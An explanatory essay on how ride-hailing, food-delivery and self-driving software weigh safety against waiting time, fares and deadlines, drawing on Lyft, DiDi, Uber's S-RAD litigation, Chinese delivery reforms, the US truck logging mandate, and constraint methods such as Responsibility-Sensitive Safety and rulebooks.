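The simplest rule sends each rider the nearest free car as soon as the request arrives. Lyft, a US ride-hailing company, instead gathers all the waiting riders and free drivers every few seconds and matches them together. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that the software gives every possible pair of rider i and driver j a weight wᵢⱼ, which measures how good the match would be. It then chooses the matches that maximise

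Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if the software matches the pair and 0 if it doesn't. Each rider gets at most one driver, and each driver at most one rider. A standard algorithm, such as the Hungarian method, finds the best total without trying every combination.

Suppose two cars are free and two riders are waiting, with these pickup times in minutes (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
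|---|---|---|
| Car A | 3 | 5 |
| Car B | 4 | 7 |

If rider 1 asks first, the nearest-car rule sends car A, which is 3 minutes away. Car B then drives 7 minutes to rider 2, so the two waits total 10 minutes. Batch matching considers both requests at once and sends A to rider 2 and B to rider 1, which reduces the total to 9 minutes. Rider 1 waits 1 minute longer, and rider 2 waits 2 minutes less.

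Now suppose the software also gives each pair a risk score. Car A with rider 2 scores 0.4, and every other pair scores 0.1. The 9-minute assignment has a total risk of 0.5, and the 10-minute assignment has a total of 0.2. If one unit of risk costs as much as λ minutes of waiting, the software switches to the slower assignment when

10 + 0.2λ < 9 + 0.5λ

which holds for any λ above 3.3 minutes. An engineer who sets λ to 3 sends car A to rider 2, and one who sets it to 4 doesn't. Either way, the engineer has made a decision about rider 2's safety.

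The engineer could instead block every pair that scores above 0.3. With two cars available, this gives the same result as a large penalty. But if car A were the only free car, blocking would leave rider 2 without a ride, whereas a penalty would still allow the match if the penalty for leaving rider 2 unmatched were larger.

### Fares, cancellations and the value of a car's position

Companies seldom minimise pickup time alone. When few drivers are free, the nearest one may be far away, and long drives to pickups leave even fewer drivers available. Azagirre and colleagues describe this downward spiral, known as the wild goose chase. The right measure may also depend on the time of day. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) tests a reward for short pickup distances in quiet periods and for total fares at peak times.

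A match also determines where the car will be when the trip ends. Lyft's software therefore learns a *value function*, V, which estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 and another earns $150, the value of being there at that hour is $225. The software updates these estimates continually from new fares and matches. The weight of a match is

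r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare and p is the probability that someone cancels. V(s) is the value of the driver's current position, and V(s′) is the value of the destination. The discount factor γ, raised to the trip's duration d, makes later earnings count for less.

For example, a driver's current position might be worth $100. One rider offers a $20 trip to a quiet suburb worth $80, and another offers a $12 trip to a busy centre worth $110. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the first trip has a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 22, so the software prefers the lower fare. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

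DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, uses a similar score. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, give it in this form:

chance of completion × (w₁ × fare + w₂ × gain in future value − w₃ × penalty)

The software rescales the three terms to between 0 and 1, so the weights are easier to compare than those of a motion planner that mixes metres, seconds and jerk. The penalty can be any quantity the business wants to discourage, such as pickup distance, waiting time or a risk score. DiDi's engineers tune the weights by searching in simulation for the values that maximise a chosen result, such as total driver income. If they tuned a risk penalty to maximise income, its weight would tend towards zero unless avoiding risky matches also raised income.

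Before matching, DiDi's software removes driver-rider pairs that are unlikely to complete the trip. It learns the cut-off from business measures that include driver income and the shares of requests that drivers accept and complete.

### Measured gains

In 2021 Lyft tested its method by switching it on and off for whole regions at a time, because if it had given the method to only half of its users, both halves would have drawn on the same drivers. With the method on, the number of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated that the extra rides were worth over $30 million a year in revenue.

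DiDi ran a similar test in five cities for two weeks, alternating between its old and new methods every three hours. Driver income rose by about 1.3%, but according to the 2026 survey, results in the smallest markets were flat or slightly negative. After DiDi fully launched the new method in one international market, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues estimated improvements of up to 5.3% in its main measures. That estimate is weaker evidence than the test because DiDi was no longer alternating between the two methods.

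These results concern service and income, and neither published formula has a term for crashes or assaults. The companies may address those separately. Azagirre and colleagues mention that Lyft has other algorithms for the safety of riders and drivers.

Averages also may not show which riders are left waiting. On Lyft's map of San Francisco at night, only the downtown area has a high value. If two riders downtown offer the same fare for trips of the same length, the one staying downtown gets a higher weight than the one going home to a quiet neighbourhood. When cars are scarce, the second rider is more likely to go without one. The 13% fall in unmatched requests shows that riders as a whole gained, but not whether those going to quiet neighbourhoods did.

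### Uber's risk score

Uber built a risk score for matches and uses it across the United States. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem*, a New York Times investigation by Steel (2025), traces the score's history using interviews, internal documents and sealed court records. In 2016, Uber's data scientists reported that safety incidents were rare but predictable. A 2017 presentation describes a model with 43 predictors, including complaints about a "creepy driver", earlier safety incidents and the number of bars near the pickup point. The model led to Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD, which scores each potential pairing of driver and rider.

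Uber tested S-RAD in Los Angeles in 2018 and found that it had "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on its basic service. This figure means little without the share of trips that S-RAD flagged, since flagging 15% of trips at random would also catch about 15% of assaults. An internal presentation a few months later nevertheless described S-RAD as potentially the most effective way to prevent sexual assaults, and by 2022 Uber had introduced it nationwide.

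More details emerged in January 2026 at the trial of Jaylynn Dean's lawsuit. Dean said that an Uber driver had raped her in Arizona in 2023. Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent* reports that S-RAD scores run from 0 to 1 and depend partly on location and time of day. Drivers who request a lot of weekend and night work get higher scores because they may be looking for easy victims. Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score leaves out the driver's gender and past complaints. If so, the deployed score omits information that the 2017 model used.

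Dean's trip scored 0.81, above the late-night average for the Phoenix area. Wong said reading the score as a probability of assault would be misleading, since Uber uses it only to compare matches. Uber did not tell Dean the score, and Wong said giving riders such information would be impractical.

Uber can downrank or block a match with a high score. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026) mentions both responses and refers to separate thresholds for day and night. Like the price λ in the example, *downranking* makes a match less likely but still possible if the alternatives are bad enough, while a block is a hard constraint. According to the trial testimony, the threshold for a block also varies by city, so Uber might allow a match in one city and block one with the same score in another.

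### The case for and against blocking more matches

According to a 2024 internal document quoted by Steel, the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied in *Uber's record on safety is clear* (2025), published the same day as Steel's article. She wrote that S-RAD had reduced the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct by 10% since its launch. She argued that the software can reduce incidents overall but can't reliably predict any single one, because the most serious reports arise from only 1 in 5 million trips. She added that blocking all late-night requests from bars would strand people and encourage them to drive drunk or walk home unsafely.

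Her argument is strong against refusing whole categories of trips but much weaker against passing over one driver when another is a few minutes away. In a recorded deposition, one of Dean's lawyers suggested that Uber could prevent half of all reported sexual assaults by blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores. Although this is only a lawyer's suggestion, it allows a rough calculation.

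Uber disclosed 12,522 reports of serious sexual assault on 6.3 billion US trips from 2017 to 2022, or about one per 500,000 trips. If the tenth of trips with the highest scores accounted for half of these reports, the rate in that group would be about one per 100,000. Uber could give each of those riders a different driver, who might take three minutes longer to arrive. If riders' time is valued at $20 an hour, the extra waiting would cost about $100,000 for each serious assault report avoided, which most people would consider a low price.

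The true price would be higher. The calculation assumes that the replacement driver poses no risk, but part of the score comes from the place and the hour, which are the same for every driver. Some riders would also have no other driver nearby. But Steel reports that Uber employees believed many assaults go unreported, so each avoided report may represent more than one avoided assault.

### Risk against other business measures

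S-RAD is one part of a matching system that also considers distance and how many drivers and riders are nearby. Uber's reply doesn't include the rate at which the system trades risk against waiting time. Steel found a 2021 brainstorming document in which Uber's stated goal was to "protect the company and set the tolerable risk level for our operations". Nilles told the newspaper that no level of sexual assault was tolerable. That is hard to dispute morally, but software that blocks some matches and allows others still needs a threshold.

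The records are more explicit about another matching rule, which pairs women drivers with women riders. Uber found that this made rides much safer for both, and introduced it in Saudi Arabia in 2019. It delayed the rule in the United States, partly because it feared political controversy and gender discrimination lawsuits, which it estimated could cost more than $100 million. It planned a US pilot for November 2024, postponed it days after the presidential election, and in July 2025 announced tests in three cities. Nilles said Uber had needed time to consider cultural and legal questions and to build a reliable service.

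Pretrial Order No. 44, dated 1 May 2026, could reveal how Uber weighed risk in individual matches. It requires Uber to disclose the trip's S-RAD score in each new lawsuit and in at least 200 existing ones. Uber must also list the other matches available at the time, with the risk score, driver's gender, and waiting time or distance for each.

Suppose the records show that Uber sent a driver with a risk score of 0.8 who was four minutes away, instead of one with a score of 0.5 who was seven minutes away. If the two matches were otherwise equal, Uber was treating one unit of risk as equivalent to less than 10 minutes of waiting. A few hundred such comparisons would narrow the range considerably. However, the disclosure form is marked confidential, so the public may never see the answers.

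The form also includes a question about whether the trip belonged to a *holdout group*, meaning trips for which Uber calculated a score but did not act on it. Comparing these trips with others is a sound way to measure whether S-RAD works, but riders in the holdout group travelled without its protection. The *Stipulation re Extension of Time for Uber to Respond to Court Inquiry* (2026), filed later that month, shows that the court had asked Uber about preserving S-RAD data.

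### What the courts have decided

The federal court has more than 3,000 similar lawsuits before it and tries a few first as test cases. In July 2025, Judge Charles Breyer rejected claims that Uber should have used "Safe Ride Matching" to limit certain pairings. SAN's *Uber claims fake receipts nullify passengers' sexual assault lawsuit* reports that he found these claims concerned choices about the service, not a defect in the app. He allowed claims over the lack of an option to match by gender. That September, a California state jury found that Uber had been negligent but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, according to Carrier Management.

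Dean's case was the first federal trial. In February 2026, the jury awarded her $8.5 million of the $144 million her lawyers had requested, according to The Star's *Uber found liable in rape by driver* (2026). The jurors held Uber responsible because the driver was its "apparent agent", but they did not find that Uber had been negligent or that its safety systems were defective, according to WTOP News' *Uber found liable in sexual assault case* (2026). The verdict therefore doesn't establish that Uber set its S-RAD threshold too high. Courthouse News reported that Uber planned to appeal over the judge's instructions on apparent agency.

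If the finding stands, it may still affect the threshold, because a company that has to pay for its drivers' assaults has a financial reason to avoid risky matches, even if no court objects to its software.

Uber settled the third scheduled federal case, brought by a woman from Texas, just before opening statements (Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*). By October 2026, plaintiffs had won the last two federal trials, according to Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026). Because the third case settled, we don't know whether another jury would have faulted the matching.

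### Robotaxi fleets and pickup spots

A robotaxi has no driver who could assault a passenger, but dispatch software still determines where it goes between trips. Lyft's method moves drivers only by matching them with riders who are going the right way, and most metrics took two or three hours to settle after Lyft switched it on. The owner of a robotaxi fleet can send an empty car directly to a busier district.

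Empty cars can hurt people too. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and the Waymo that floodwater swept into a creek in San Antonio were both empty. A value function that counts only future fares omits this risk. Suppose that moving a car 3 km raises its expected fares by $1.50 and costs $1 in electricity and wear. The software sends the car because it expects to gain 50 cents. But at the crash rate for human drivers on Californian main streets, and an illustrative $50,000 per crash, the trip also adds about 66 cents in expected crash costs. If the software included these costs, it would leave the car where it is. For a robotaxi that crashes half as often as human drivers, the trip would add only 33 cents in crash costs, and the move would be worthwhile.

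Where the car stops also matters. The published scores of Lyft and DiDi can include the time or distance to a pickup, but they have no term for what the rider has to do to reach the car. A car that stops on the far side of the road may arrive 40 seconds sooner because it doesn't have to turn around. If the rider's time is valued at $20 an hour, that saving is worth about 22 cents. If preventing a death is valued at $11.6 million, the saving justifies making the rider cross only if crossing adds less than about a 1 in 52 million chance of being killed. The added risk might be that low on a quiet street with a crossing, but it almost certainly isn't on a fast road at night.

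A stop in a cycle lane shifts the risk to people who have no part in the trip. Suppose, for illustration, that it saves the rider a 30-second walk, worth about 17 cents, and forces six cyclists to merge into traffic. The stop is worthwhile only if merging adds less than about a 1 in 400 million chance of death for each cyclist, even before counting injuries. Engineers can remove cycle lanes from the list of permitted stopping places. The extra distance is a minor inconvenience for most riders but may be impossible for someone who uses a wheelchair, so the software also needs a safe, accessible stopping place for that rider.

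## Delivery deadlines and the monitoring of human drivers

When a food delivery platform assigns a meal to a rider on an electric scooter, its software also sets a delivery deadline. The rider controls the scooter and decides how to meet that deadline, including whether to stop at a red light. For years, a late delivery in China could cost a freelance rider half the fee.

### How a deadline can shrink

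Suppose a platform predicts each delivery time from recent deliveries and uses the prediction as a deadline. Riders can't foresee a slow kitchen or a full lift, so they aim to arrive a few minutes early. If the deadline is tight, they gain those minutes by running red lights or riding against traffic. The platform then uses their delivery times to make its next prediction, without any record that the rider who took 34 minutes ran two red lights.

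In the following example, a 3 km delivery takes 36 minutes if the rider obeys every rule. The software sets the deadline two minutes above the recent average, and riders aim to arrive four minutes before the deadline. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Round | Recent average | Deadline | Riders' time | Minutes gained by breaking rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 38 | 34 | 2 |
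| 3 | 34 | 36 | 32 | 4 |

In the fourth round the deadline would be 34 minutes, and a rider who obeyed every rule would normally be late. The deadline falls by two minutes a round, even if no manager asks for it, because the riders' four-minute margin is larger than the software's two-minute allowance. The fall would stop if the allowance were at least four minutes, or if the software calculated the deadline from the distance and a lawful speed instead of the riders' own times. Riders who obey the rules pull the average back up, but only while they stay in the job.

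### The evidence from Chinese food delivery

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. A former station manager for Meituan, one of China's two largest food delivery platforms, said that the time limit for a 3 km delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. The limit for a 2 km delivery by a Beijing rider for Ele.me, the other large platform, dropped from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019.

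One rider in Shanghai told the magazine that he rode against the traffic on almost every order, which he thought saved five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the orders he could deliver in a day. Sometimes the deadline was itself based on an illegal route. A video blogger who worked briefly for Meituan found that its app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. The app also based its time estimate on the shortest route, even when most of that route went the wrong way. In a 2017 article, Meituan's engineers had listed efficiency, experience and cost as the measures for their system to optimise.

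These accounts are good evidence of shorter deadlines and dangerous riding, but weaker evidence that the software shortened the deadlines by itself. Caixin Global's *Driven by algorithms, food giants' delivery riders win small reprieve* (2020) described a cycle in which drivers race to meet time goals "only to see them reduced the next time around". Cooperativa's *China entrega nuevas normas a repartidores y reordena el trabajo en plataformas* (2026) reported that deadlines could shrink when the system detected that earlier trips had been faster. Both are journalists' descriptions. The station manager remembered three notices from Meituan to speed up, which suggests that managers also cut the limits on purpose. Average times can also fall for harmless reasons, such as having more riders or grouping orders better.

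In Chengdu, traffic police recorded 196 crashes involving delivery riders in 2018, with 155 casualties. These counts don't show why riders were hurt. Without the distance ridden, they also can't show whether riding became more dangerous per kilometre as delivery time limits shortened.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing traffic violations in the online food delivery industry*, surveyed 203 riders in Xi'an and interviewed 23. The usual limit of 30 to 40 minutes included the ride to the restaurant and the wait for the food, which left 20 to 30 minutes or less for the ride to the customer. The riders generally thought it was difficult to deliver on time without breaking traffic laws. Those who delivered more orders per day were more likely to commit violations. The researchers attribute the violations to short limits combined with heavy workloads, but causation could partly run the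 other way, since riders who ignore red lights can deliver more orders.

Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 sources in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*. Most of the studies surveyed riders only once, and many relied on self-reports. Few followed riders over time or tested a remedy. Fatigue competes with time pressure as an explanation for crashes. The median rider in a Guangzhou survey cited by the review worked 63 hours a week. Riders may run red lights because they are tired or because they are rushed, and a one-time survey can't easily distinguish the two causes. The most direct evidence for time pressure is a Hangzhou study in which riders who thought a crash was likely still took risks, mainly because of income pressure and strict time limits.

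### From fines to points

The day after the *Renwu* report, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility, which Sixth Tone reported was meant to let them slow down in traffic. In the example above, eight extra minutes would raise the software's allowance to ten, well above the riders' margin, and the deadline would stop shrinking. This assumes Meituan added the minutes to the deadline and did not later shorten the prediction on which the deadline is based. Ele.me instead let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics said shifted the responsibility to customers.

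Platforms took longer to end fines for lateness. Meituan stopped fining its dedicated riders in 2022 and began testing points in place of fines for freelance riders in December 2024, according to City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders*. In November 2026, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions announced that Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale (formerly Ele.me) had abolished all such fines. The change was part of agreements with 18 platforms that cover more than 25 million workers. A platform that loosened its rules alone risked losing out to its rivals, as 赵 (2026) explains in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人*. An industry-wide agreement removes that obstacle to reform.

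Riders who are late still lose points. At Meituan, a rider whose score falls too low has to take training or stop accepting orders for a time. Riders for Taobao Flash Sale said a low score brings them longer and less desirable trips. Lateness can therefore still cost a rider money, though the loss comes later and is harder to predict.

In some of the trial cities, the rate of late orders rose by about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), which doesn't name the source of the figures. One rider told the site that he no longer panicked at red lights. But neither figure measures crashes or traffic violations. The small rise in lateness could mean that riders never needed to break the rules to be on time, or that the points keep them hurrying as much as the fines did.

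### Stopping the clock at red lights

Some newer rules change the deadline itself. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that since July 2026, the app in parts of Suzhou has recorded how long a rider waits at red lights and extended the deadline by that amount. Meituan has described another method, which adds time based on the average stop at each junction, according to 云飞's *美团推进算法治理优化* (2026).

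The two methods give riders different incentives to stop at red lights. If the average stop at a junction is one minute, the averaging method gives every rider an extra minute, so a rider who runs the light gains a minute on the deadline. In Suzhou, a rider who runs the light gets no extra time and so gains nothing. If Meituan calculates the average from riders' own stops, each rider who runs the light also lowers it for everyone else, so the average can shrink in the same way as the deadline.

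*영화 '북경자전거'와 25년후 베이징 택배 기사* (최, 2026) reports that officials in Beijing and Shanghai met the platforms in August 2026 and agreed that delivery times should be based on an average speed of 15 km/h, not top speed. The time for a 3 km trip would then be 12 minutes however fast riders had gone in the past, so faster riding would no longer shorten deadlines. The article also presents pausing the delivery countdown at red lights as agreed policy in both cities, but Xinhua describes it as a pledge for future trials in parts of Beijing.

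None of this removes the incentive to hurry when the platform pays by the order. A rider who saves a minute by running a red light can start the next delivery a minute sooner, whatever the deadline. Meituan pays riders for obeying traffic lights. In 2025 it spent 70 million yuan on nearly 1.28 million of these rewards, an average of about 55 yuan each. By comparison, one rider in the *Renwu* report earned 6.5 yuan per delivery.

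Meituan also logs riders off after 12 hours of working on orders. This limits fatigue from Meituan work, but a rider who wants the same income now has to earn it in fewer hours. A US rule for truck drivers created the same incentive to rush, and researchers have measured the effects.

### Electronic logs in American trucks

US truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours a day, within a 14-hour window, according to FreightWaves. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. In December 2017, the federal trucking regulator began requiring nearly all trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. Strict enforcement began in April 2018. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

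Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested whether the federal rule requiring truck monitoring devices changed violations and crashes, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* explains that many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule hardly affected them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group. If violations or crashes changed among small carriers but not in this group, the rule was a more likely cause than the weather or the economy.

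The rule did what it was directly meant to do. Before it, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The figure fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement. In MH&L's *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers also compared average weekly counts of unsafe driving and crashes in roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018:

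| Type of carrier | Unsafe driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar to owner-operators |
| Large carriers that own their trucks | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

Unsafe driving here includes speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely. The percentages in the table are raw changes. The published study reports a 26% increase in unsafe driving violations for single-truck carriers. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that crashes rose by 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks.

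The likely explanation is that most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. As an illustration, a driver might once have covered 660 miles a day by driving for 12 hours at an average of 55 mph and falsifying the log to show 11. With an electronic log, the driver has to stop after 11 hours and can cover the same distance only by averaging 60 mph. At 60 mph, the truck needs about 19% more distance to brake to a stop than at 55. The regulator had fixed the hours and left the pay unchanged, but drivers could still adjust their speed. Scott told FreightWaves that lower productivity meant drivers "have had to try to work faster".

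Delays at warehouses add to the pressure. A driver for a large carrier can often drop off a trailer and leave with another, but an owner-operator usually has to wait while workers load or unload the truck, and the 14-hour window keeps running. Delivery riders also lose time waiting at restaurants, so Meituan's reported 18% cut in waiting times at trial restaurants may help safety more than a warning to ride carefully.

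The study's evidence on crashes is weaker than its evidence on violations. After accounting for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, the researchers concluded only that crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. Weekly crashes for all trucks averaged 1,717 before the rule, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 afterwards, according to The Truckers Report's *Whoops! ELD mandate actually increases accidents, unsafe driving behavior, says report*. Light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, so winter weather could explain much of the temporary rise. Overall, crashes remained almost unchanged, though the government had expected them to fall.

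Later crash statistics don't settle the question. Fatal crashes involving large trucks rose by 5.4% per mile travelled between 2016 and 2020, but that period began before the rule and ended during the pandemic. Overdrive's *ELD mandate and crashes* acknowledges that crash rates were generally higher after the rule but expresses doubt that anyone can show the rule was the cause.

An earlier study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which the regulator commissioned, had found safety benefits from electronic recorders. OOIDA's *Review of FMCSA's Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2018) points out that the study's data came from 11 carriers and was skewed towards large ones. OOIDA represents owner-operators and opposed the rule, but the objection is sound. Both results may still be right, because a large carrier that chooses to install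 recorders can change its schedules to fit, while an owner-operator who has to install one may only be able to make up the lost miles by hurrying.

### Scores from cameras and phone apps

Delivery companies can monitor much more than drivers' hours. Motion sensors in a van or a phone can detect hard braking, sharp turns and speeding, and cameras can detect phone use or a missed stop sign. Software combines these events into a score, which a manager may use to coach drivers, pay bonuses or decide who keeps a route. Meituan gives its riders a safety score, and its AI assistant can detect riding against traffic.

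Drivers adapt to how they are scored. Suppose an app deducts points for braking harder than, say, 3 m/s², and a van travelling at 50 km/h is 30 metres from a light that turns amber. Even if the driver reacts instantly, stopping at the line requires braking at about 3.2 m/s², which loses points. Driving through loses none unless a camera also monitors the light. A company could excuse hard braking at lights or add the camera, but the driver would still have the same number of parcels to deliver. The driver might then save time by parking in a cycle lane or running across the road with a parcel, which the van's sensors don't record.

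A better score is therefore weak evidence of safer driving. Hard braking was much more strongly linked to crashes in Virginia than in California, and those figures compare roads rather than drivers. The truck study shows that the monitored behaviour can improve a great deal without a fall in crashes.

Counting crashes would be a better test of monitoring, but it takes a large fleet. At the crash rate for Californian main streets, 1,000 vans each driving 20,000 miles a year would have about 141 crashes. If monitoring prevented a fifth of them, the next year's total would be about 113, a drop just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A smaller company would need several years of data, or a comparison with similar vans that it didn't monitor. Scores arrive every day, so it is tempting to judge monitoring by them instead.

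### What carries over to driverless fleets

A driverless car loses no pay when it is late. A deadline changes how it drives only if engineers put lateness into its objective, or adjust other weights until the cars arrive on time. But the operator does earn more from faster trips. If a robotaxi completes 30 trips a day at $15 each, and each takes up 20 minutes, saving one minute per trip makes room for about 1.6 more trips, worth $24. Over a year, a fleet of 1,000 cars would bring in more than $8 million extra. (These figures are illustrative.)

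Deadlines could therefore shrink in the same way inside the company. Its software would predict arrival times from the fleet's recent trips, managers would see that some cars were late, and engineers would lower the weight on caution until the cars were on time. The faster trips would then shorten the next predictions. A single software update can change every car in a fleet overnight, whereas thousands of riders each decide for themselves how much risk to take.

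A hard constraint to stop at red lights would block the riders' most obvious shortcut, but a car could still save time in other ways, such as following more closely, accepting smaller gaps and passing parked vans faster. A regulator that checked only red lights could repeat the mistake of the trucking rule, even though driverless cars don't get tired and need no limit on hours. Unlike the trucker, the operator has cars that can record their speeds, gaps and braking on every trip, so it can check what else changed after it tightened one rule.

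Deadlines set for people can also affect driverless cars through training data, if a policy imitates recordings of delivery drivers in a hurry.

Driverless fleets still employ people, including remote assistants. If a company scores these assistants on how quickly they clear each request, the assistants are in much the same position as delivery riders. Telling the car to proceed takes a few seconds, while checking every camera for someone lying beside the car takes longer and lowers the assistant's score.

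## Ways of writing objectives so that safety is not traded away

When an objective adds safety to other terms, a large enough gain in another term can outweigh a loss of safety. Engineers can forbid certain actions outright, rank goals by priority, assign every outcome a monetary value, or learn which driving people prefer. Under each method, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but that decision is made in a different part of the software.

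### Hard constraints and the safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of hard constraints called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They designed RSS so that a car never causes a crash, but they couldn't promise that it would never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it.

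The simplest constraint covers following another car in the same lane. It assumes a bad case in which the car in front brakes hard, and the car behind speeds up for a moment before its software reacts and then brakes only moderately. The car behind must leave a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. ρ is the response time, a is the most the car behind might accelerate during that time, b is the minimum braking it then applies, and B is the hardest braking assumed for the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

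If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the gap is

d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

For one response time after the gap becomes too small, the car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still unsafe, it must remain stopped.

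Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. A crash can't happen until the gap has become unsafe, and from that moment the required braking is enough to stop in time. Each period with an unsafe gap therefore ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to confirm that the rule prevents collisions for motion along the lane.

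Whoever chooses the parameters still has to trade safety against progress. The table shows the effect of changing only B, the assumed braking of the car in front. The last column assumes a lane full of five-metre cars that all keep exactly the required gap.

| Assumed lead braking | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Unlimited | 81.5 m | 830 |

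If engineers shorten the following gap by assuming that the lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and it brakes at 8, the proof no longer applies. In the formula's worst case, the car behind would hit the lead car at about 29 km/h. It would stop in time if it braked harder than the minimum the formula assumes, so avoiding a crash depends on its brakes and the road surface.

Choosing a value for B also means trading travel time against crash risk. On an open road, an extra 8.3 metres of gap makes the car arrive 0.4 seconds later, which costs about a quarter of a cent if time is valued at $20 an hour. If a rear-end crash costs an illustrative $50,000, the shorter gap is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra crash in about 22 million trips. On a crowded road, the longer gap also delays the drivers behind, so the case for it is weaker. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the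 trade-off and argue that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads.

### When constraints conflict

Hard constraints can conflict and leave a car with no permitted action. RSS avoids this for following distances by making every constraint an upper limit on the car's acceleration. Each other vehicle on the road sets a limit, and if the car obeys the lowest one, it obeys them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if the rule also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because a car with a braking vehicle in front of it could then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

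Constraints from different sources don't share a common form. An engineer might require 1.5 metres of clearance from every cyclist and forbid crossing a solid centre line. A self-driving taxi that obeys both rules can't overtake a cyclist on a narrow street. If the cyclist has stopped to fix a chain, the taxi waits until the repair is finished.

Overcautious rules about other drivers can have the same effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car that changes lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust their speed. In dense traffic, the car would never find a gap and would block the road. They therefore wanted RSS to permit reasonably agile driving, on the assumption that other people will also take reasonable care.

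Conflicts between constraints are most dangerous in an emergency. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a cyclist falls 14 metres ahead. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it will still hit the cyclist at about 32 km/h. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid line separates it from the taxi's lane. If both "do not collide" and "do not cross a solid line" are hard constraints, every trajectory breaks one of them, and the constraints give the planner no way to choose which to break.

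### Priority orders

A *rulebook* resolves such conflicts by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, with zero for full compliance. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, A breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly than B.

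In the case of the fallen cyclist, the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing solid lines, so the planner crosses the line, breaking the lower rule to satisfy the higher one. If a lorry were coming the other way, crossing would break the collision rule too. A Tesla in Romania did collide with an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

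No trajectory is off limits in a rulebook. The planner must pick the least bad option even when all are terrible, so it matters how each rule measures a violation. Censi and colleagues advise against a speed rule that gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, because once a car had to exceed the limit briefly, slowing down again would not lower its violation score. They suggest counting the time spent above the limit instead and, for collisions with people, measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then lowers the score even when the car can't avoid the crash, an incentive that the software in Uber's Tempe car lacked.

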